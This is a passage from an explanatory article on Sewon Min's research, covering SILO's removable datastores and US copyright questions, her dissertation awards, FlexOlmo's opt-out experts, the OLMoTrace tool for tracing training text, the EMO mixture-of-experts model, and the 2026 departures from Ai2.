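SILO can show which passages it retrieved, so Rowling could receive credit for hers. With an ordinary model, researchers have to estimate afterwards which training documents influenced an output. But SILO's record is partial, because part of each prediction still comes from the model's parameters and can't be traced to the datastore.

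If Rowling opted out, the developers could delete the novel from the datastore without any retraining. To test the effect of removal, the team had SILO predict each of the seven novels with the other six either in the datastore or left out. The average perplexity was 12.9 with the other novels, 16.5 without them, and 17.4 with no datastore at all, so removing the series took away most of the datastore's benefit.

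Min and colleagues guarantee that deleted text cannot contribute to later predictions. This guarantee covers only the deleted entries, so a long quotation from the novel in someone else's book would stay until somebody removed it too. In the experiment, they also did not test whether SILO would copy out a novel in its datastore, and they acknowledge that SILO does nothing by itself to prevent such copying.

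### Does a datastore lower the legal risk?

In the United States, the fair use doctrine permits some uses of copyrighted work without a licence. Courts consider, among other things, whether the use is "transformative", which roughly means that it gives the work a new purpose. Min and colleagues argue that attribution and opt-out would strengthen a fair use defence, but they do not claim that SILO removes the legal risk. Developers might still need permission to put a work in the datastore.

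In May 2025, the US Copyright Office published a report that undercuts part of this reasoning. According to PPC Land's *US Copyright Office releases major AI training report amid intensifying copyright debate*, the Office concluded that training a model on diverse data will "often be transformative". The law firm Sidley, in *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*, explains that the Office considered RAG less likely to be transformative when it is used to summarise or abridge copyrighted works. PPC Land also notes that RAG involves copying works into a retrieval database.

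So SILO may move copyrighted text to a use that is harder to defend. The Office's remarks about summaries best fit retrieval in context, where the model reads a particular passage before generating text. They fit kNN-LM less well, since it only changes the probabilities of the next token. But both methods start by copying the works into a datastore, and deleting a book after its owner objects does not undo that copying.

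The Office did not conclude that all training is fair use either. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues* quotes its view that fairness depends on which works a developer used, where they came from and what they were used for. Lachlan Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that as of 5 November 2026, US courts had not yet decided whether companies may train on copyrighted work.

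The court decisions so far are narrow. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge analysed training on books separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated copies in a central library, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. This matters for SILO because a developer could be allowed to use a text in one way and still be liable for how it obtained or stored the copy. A federal appeals court has since ruled against a defunct legal research start-up in a dispute over Westlaw content. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that lawyers expect pending AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately.

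The legal case for opt-out is stronger in privacy law. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Deleting an entry from a datastore takes far less computation than retraining a model, although it is unclear how the GDPR applies to training.

SILO might also work best if data owners consent. Min and colleagues suggest that an owner could refuse to let a developer train on a work but allow it in a datastore, and be paid each time the work contributes to a prediction. That would avoid much of the fair use question.

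Some of the old books in the low-risk corpus are out of copyright in the United States but not elsewhere, and the team did not filter out personal information. The paper also warns that relying on old books could make a model more prone to toxic or racist output.

Min told the ACM in June 2025 that leaving all copyrighted text out of training "could lead to a significant drop in model performance". That same month, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. The Llama models dated from 2023 and were no longer among the best, but the result suggests that a larger and more varied open corpus can, without a datastore, recover much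 of the performance SILO lost. The SILO paper also proposed separating low-risk and high-risk data into different experts, an idea Min later pursued in FlexOlmo.

### Awards for the dissertation

The dissertation won three awards. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave Min its first doctoral dissertation award in 2025, choosing her from 29 nominees. The jury cited "key insights into the behavior and capabilities of large language models", particularly in-context learning, and the influence of her findings on the field. The award includes publication in *Computational Linguistics*, which is why the dissertation also has a journal version.

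The Allen School gave her a William Chan Memorial Dissertation Award, which recognises dissertations of exceptional merit and commemorates a former graduate student. She also won the 2024 Innovation in Technology Award from the Western Association of Graduate Schools (WAGS) and ProQuest, for technology that offers a creative solution to a major problem. The University of Washington linked this award to her work on nonparametric models.

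Min also received honourable mentions for two other awards, both for 2024. One was the ACM's Doctoral Dissertation Award, which Ashish Sharma, also from UW, won for work on AI and mental health. Alexander Kelley of the University of Illinois received an honourable mention too. The ACM credited Min's dissertation with greatly improving the understanding of how large language models work and with providing a roadmap for the next generation. UW professor Ed Lazowska told GeekWire that American universities produce more than 2,000 computer science dissertations a year, and that UW had never before had a winner and an honourable mention in the same year. Min won the ACL's dissertation award, for which Sharma received an honourable mention.

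Min received an honourable mention for the 2024 dissertation award given jointly by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and ACM SIGAI, the ACM's special interest group on AI. Frederik Kunstner of the University of British Columbia also received an honourable mention, and Shunyu Yao of Princeton won the award for work on language agents. ACM SIGAI cited Min's "pioneering work on the science and engineering of language models", including in-context learning and nonparametric models. Akari Asai, another UW graduate, shared the 2025 award for a dissertation on retrieval-augmented language models. She and Min had taught a tutorial on the subject in 2023.

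### Fellowships and other honours

Min graduated first in her department at Seoul National University and won the university's computer science prize for the best undergraduate thesis. Her 2023 CV lists two doctoral fellowships, one from the Korea Foundation for Advanced Studies (2018–2023) and one from JP Morgan (2022–23). She was one of 11 students in JP Morgan's 2022 class, according to the Allen School (2022). She was also one of the EECS Rising Stars of 2022.

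In 2025, *MIT Technology Review* included Min in its Innovators Under 35 list for Asia Pacific. It cited SILO, FActScore, and REPLUG, which lets a language model use retrieved text even when developers cannot access its parameters. It also cited her part in building a trillion-token datastore. The SILO datastores had held at most about a billion tokens, and the dissertation had left open whether much larger ones could improve language models the way more parameters and training data had.

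## Ai2 and UC Berkeley since 2024

### Two posts

Min joined Ai2 as a research scientist after finishing her PhD in the summer of 2024. At the end of January 2025, the University of Washington reported that she was preparing for a full-time faculty post at Berkeley. She listed Berkeley as an affiliation on a paper that April but was still incoming faculty in early June. By 24 June, the ACM called her an assistant professor, so the post probably began around mid-2025.

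Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014. Its main language models are called OLMo. GeekWire notes that Ai2, unlike most leading AI developers, releases its models' training data and code as well as their parameters. This helps Min's work because tracing a model's output to its training text requires access to that text.

At Berkeley, Min belongs to the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab and the Berkeley NLP (natural language processing) Group. On her home page in mid-2026, she wrote that she takes PhD students every year and was recruiting postdoctoral researchers. An earlier version of the page mentioned a postdoc to be hired jointly with Ai2 and based in Berkeley. She also advertised an autumn 2026 course, CS 294-288, to students at any level who could pass a qualification quiz. Undergraduates who want to do research with her must already know the material of CS 288,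 Berkeley's graduate NLP course.

### Mixture of experts

Most language models consist of a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention stage lets each token draw on the tokens before it, and a feedforward network then processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, each layer has several feedforward networks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token.

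Let $\mathbf x$ be the list of numbers that represents a token at some layer, and let $M_i$ be the $i$-th expert. The router multiplies $\mathbf x$ by a matrix $\mathbf W_r$ to get one score per expert, $r(\mathbf x) = \mathbf W_r \mathbf x$. The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores:

$$\mathbf y = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{Top}k(r(\mathbf x))} \mathrm{softmax}(r(\mathbf x)_i)\, M_i(\mathbf x).$$

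Developers mostly use this design to save computation, because a model can have many parameters and use only some of them on each token. Min co-authored OLMoE, an open model of this kind from 2024. Her next project instead used experts to keep different owners' data in different parts of a model.

### FlexOlmo: training together without sharing data

*FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presented a method for organisations to build a model together while each keeps its own data. Min was the last author, and Ai2 (2025) described her as the project's research lead. Unlike SILO, which kept sensitive text out of the model's parameters, FlexOlmo trains some parameters on it, but the owner of the text can later withdraw those parameters.

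Suppose a newspaper publisher wants to contribute its archive:

1. Ai2 trains an ordinary model on public text and gives the publisher a copy.
2. The publisher duplicates the feedforward network in each layer, which gives it a small mixture of two experts. It freezes one copy, along with the attention stages, and trains the other on its articles.
3. The router needs a row of numbers for the new expert. The publisher starts with an average of vectors that represent a sample of its articles, and adjusts the row during training.
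4. The publisher sends back the trained expert and its row. The articles stay on its own computers.
5. Ai2 adds the expert to those from other owners and stacks all the rows to form the router's matrix $\mathbf W_r$.
6. If the publisher later opts out, Ai2 deletes the expert and its row, with no retraining.

In the second step, each owner's expert is trained alongside the same frozen copy of the public model, so it indirectly learns to work with the other owners' experts without training with them. In a smaller test with four experts, leaving out this step cut the average score from 46.7 to 38.8 and the maths score from 51.5 to 19.3.

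One difficulty remains. The publisher's expert has competed for tokens only with the public expert, never with a hospital's or a bank's. The team therefore adds a negative number $b_i$ to each private expert's score. If $s_i$ is the score before this change and $s_{\text{pub}}$ is the public expert's score, the private expert now wins only if

$$s_i - s_{\text{pub}} > |b_i|.$$

Owners can also pick out public documents that resemble their private ones, which Ai2 can use to fine-tune the router after merging.

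### How well FlexOlmo worked

The public model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of web text. The team added seven experts, each trained on 50 billion tokens of one kind of text. This brought the total to 37 billion parameters, with 20 billion active at a time. The private data were mostly stand-ins, such as news articles from the public web and Reddit posts that had once been free to download.

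The table compares FlexOlmo with the public model and with a copy of that model trained further on the relevant kind of text.

| Task | Public model | Copy trained on relevant text | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Scientific papers | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 |

The average across all task groups rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for FlexOlmo. Shi and colleagues report a 41% improvement, but these averages imply about 24%, so they presumably calculated it differently. Maths and code, which the public model could barely do, account for just over half of the ten-point gain.

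Min told Ai2 that the combined model would be better than any model a single data owner could have trained alone. That is true of average scores, since none of the specialised copies averaged more than 41.8. But an owner who only cared about maths, code or poetry would have got a better model by training alone.

FlexOlmo also beat earlier ways of combining separately trained models. The best of these, which averages the models' predictions, scored 47.6, though it beat FlexOlmo on code. In the four-expert test, the team also trained an ordinary mixture of experts on all the data pooled. It scored 51.5 to FlexOlmo's 47.8, but took about twice as much computation to train. With the same computation as FlexOlmo, enough to train on only half the data, it scored 46.3.

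### What opting out removes

Will Knight of *WIRED*, quoted in Ai2's newsletter, compared removing data from a trained model to recovering the eggs from a finished cake. FlexOlmo avoids this problem by never mixing one owner's data into the shared parameters. When the team removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

The guarantee covers everything the expert learned from its owner's data. As with SILO, it does not cover copies of that data elsewhere, such as any on the web that the public model trained on. An expert can only be removed whole, so removing one article would mean retraining it. If the expert has been published, deleting it from Ai2's model does not delete other people's copies.

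Sharing an expert can also leak some of the text it was trained on. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the maths data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and generated ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo and 1.6% from an ordinary model trained on the maths data. The rate was 0.1% for a model that had not been trained on the documents, probably because some openings have only one likely continuation. For private or sensitive data, the team recommends differential privacy, a training method that puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the model.

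Size is another drawback, because each expert is as big as a complete model. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) reports that this was a problem for Danish Foundation Models, a project to build open models for Danish. FlexOlmo suited the project because Danish hospitals, universities and public bodies hold useful text that they cannot share, but the project's partners often had only modest computers. Jacob Nielsen and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark built a version called FlexMoRE, which replaces most of the experts with much smaller approximations. Their best version outperformed a comparable model with full-size experts while using less than a third of the parameters. Ai2 had no part in the research, so it is good evidence that the design is useful to others.

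### OLMoTrace: matching output to training text

Unlike SILO, an ordinary model has no record of its sources, so people can only search for them afterwards. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that does this for Ai2's models. Jiacheng Liu, a doctoral student at UW, led the work, and Min was one of about 30 co-authors.

OLMoTrace looks for stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. For the largest OLMo model at the time, that meant searching 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. To make this fast, the team built an index in advance. The index works as if the training text had been copied out from every possible starting point and the copies sorted alphabetically. Copies that begin with the same phrase are next to each other, so a computer can find the phrase quickly, as a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

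OLMoTrace finds the longest match from a given point in the answer by searching its index for the whole rest of the answer. The full text is rarely there, but one of the two entries next to where it would be must share the longest possible opening with it. Each starting point therefore needs only one search, and the searches can run at the same time.

Many matches are commonplace phrases. To filter these out, the tool multiplies together how frequent each token $t$ in a stretch $s$ is in the training data:

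$$P(s) = \prod_{t \in s} p(t).$$

Long stretches with unusual words get the lowest values. OLMoTrace keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens in the answer, starting with those that have the lowest values, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping stretches and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and their documents took 4.5 seconds on average.

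In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace found the wording in the training data and linked to a web page that contained it. In another, the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and OLMoTrace matched the line "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of Hobbit fan fiction.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model took them from that document. Liu and colleagues advise against treating the documents as causes of the output or evidence for it. The page about the Space Needle, for instance, could have been wrong, or the model could have learned the fact from a differently worded page.

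The lack of a match also does not show that the model wrote something original. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions, and each new name broke the match. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results, although it did better on very short passages.

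Other researchers have used the tool to study how models reason. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to an OLMo model's answers to moral questions in several languages and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only 1% were in its final decision. The second figure may be low just because a decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it.

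According to the Allen School, OLMoTrace won the Best Demo Paper award at the ACL's 2025 conference, where Min also received her dissertation award. It can work with any model, but the person running it needs all of that model's training data. Most companies keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot use OLMoTrace to check those companies' models.

### EMO: letting the experts find their own subjects

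FlexOlmo's developers had to decide in advance which data each expert would learn from. An ordinary mixture of experts needs no such plan, but its experts rarely specialise in recognisable subjects. Min argued in an invited talk at ICLR 2026, *Are Mixture-of-Experts Modular?*, that this lack of specialisation makes it hard to use some of the experts without the rest. She described a remedy she then called ModMoE, which appears to be what Ai2 released as EMO in May 2026.

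Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, started from the observation that the tokens in a document usually concern the same subject. During training, EMO makes all of a document's tokens choose from a shared pool of experts. If $p_t$ is the list of probabilities that the router gives the experts for token $t$, and the document has $T$ tokens, the pool is the $d$ experts with the highest average:

$$\mathcal D = \mathrm{Top}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right).$$

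Similar documents tend to get similar pools, so groups of experts gradually specialise without anyone labelling the documents by subject. The pool size $d$ varies at random between documents, because a model trained with a single size worked poorly with any other size.

This seems to conflict with a standard part of training, which pushes the router to spread work evenly among the experts. Developers usually balance the work across a few documents at a time, which would scatter each document's tokens over many experts. Wang and colleagues balanced it across a much larger set of documents, so that each document's tokens could stay within its own pool of experts while the set as a whole used every expert.

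EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token, and 128 experts, of which eight are always or temporarily in use. The team trained it on a trillion tokens, followed by a shorter final phase of 50 billion, and trained an ordinary mixture of experts in the same way for comparison. They then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject such as physics or history and tested the reduced models on questions about it:

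| Experts kept | EMO's loss | Ordinary model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

One prompt with a few worked examples was enough to identify the right experts. Someone who needs a model for one subject could therefore load a fraction of EMO and save most of the memory.

The full EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the ordinary model on four of five sets of tests and slightly higher on the fifth. Wang and colleagues describe this as matching the ordinary model's performance. Both models are small (EMO solved only 12% of the problems in a test of primary-school maths), so it is not yet known whether the method works as well at the size of leading models.

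The experts in the two models learned different things. In an example from Ai2's *EMO* paper (2026), EMO sends nearly all of a health article's tokens to experts associated with health and medicine, while the ordinary model groups many of them by features such as possessives and the word "the".

Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off experts associated with gambling or adult content in a product for children, or restrict access to biomedical ones. They also suggest monitoring which experts a model uses, since a maths answer that relied heavily on creative-writing experts might need checking. They have not tested either idea. EMO cannot replace FlexOlmo for letting data owners opt out, because documents from many owners train the same experts and attention stages, so deleting an expert does not remove any one owner's data.

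### Departures from Ai2 in 2026

On 12 March 2026, Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Later that month, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring him, Hajishirzi, Ranjay Krishna and the former chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their posts at UW. GeekWire later counted at least ten people who had moved from Ai2 to Microsoft's Superintelligence team, including the core of the OLMo group: Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski.

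Min lost several close colleagues, among them her former adviser Hajishirzi. Seven of the ten were co-authors of FlexOlmo.

Money was part of the reason. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, said a nonprofit would find it very hard to keep building models at the largest scale. People familiar with the finances told GeekWire that Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Allen's instructions, was replacing its general annual grant with funding for individual proposals. They expected the foundation to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The foundation said Ai2's work and mission were unchanged.

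Ai2 said the same of its mission and described the losses as "a small number of departures". It pointed to a new computing cluster, part of a $152 million project funded by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia to build open models for science. Noah Smith, the UW professor who leads that project, stayed at Ai2. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 began a week of open releases that included tools for training models and research agents.

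Min was not among the people GeekWire named. On 2 July 2026, Ai2 described her as a research scientist at the institute and an assistant professor at Berkeley.

### Her public views

In her June 2025 interview with the ACM, Min said the most important challenges for language models would be making them "factual, precise, and controllable". She called current models remarkable but not yet reliable enough for uses where even rare errors carry significant risk.

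She also wanted new designs that let models use data in ways that serve its owners' interests. Models often can't use important sources, such as the knowledge held by national laboratories and recent news articles, because of privacy, policy or ownership. She said a better design might credit owners when a model uses their data, let them control or remove it, or let a model learn from the data without moving it off their computers. FlexOlmo, released the following month, offers the last two but does not credit owners for individual answers.

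By July 2026, she was also making an economic case for building models in separate parts. She called decentralised training "a practical necessity" and told Ai2 that such methods can help ensure that the benefits of AI "are not consolidated in just a few hands" as the most advanced models become more expensive to train and run.
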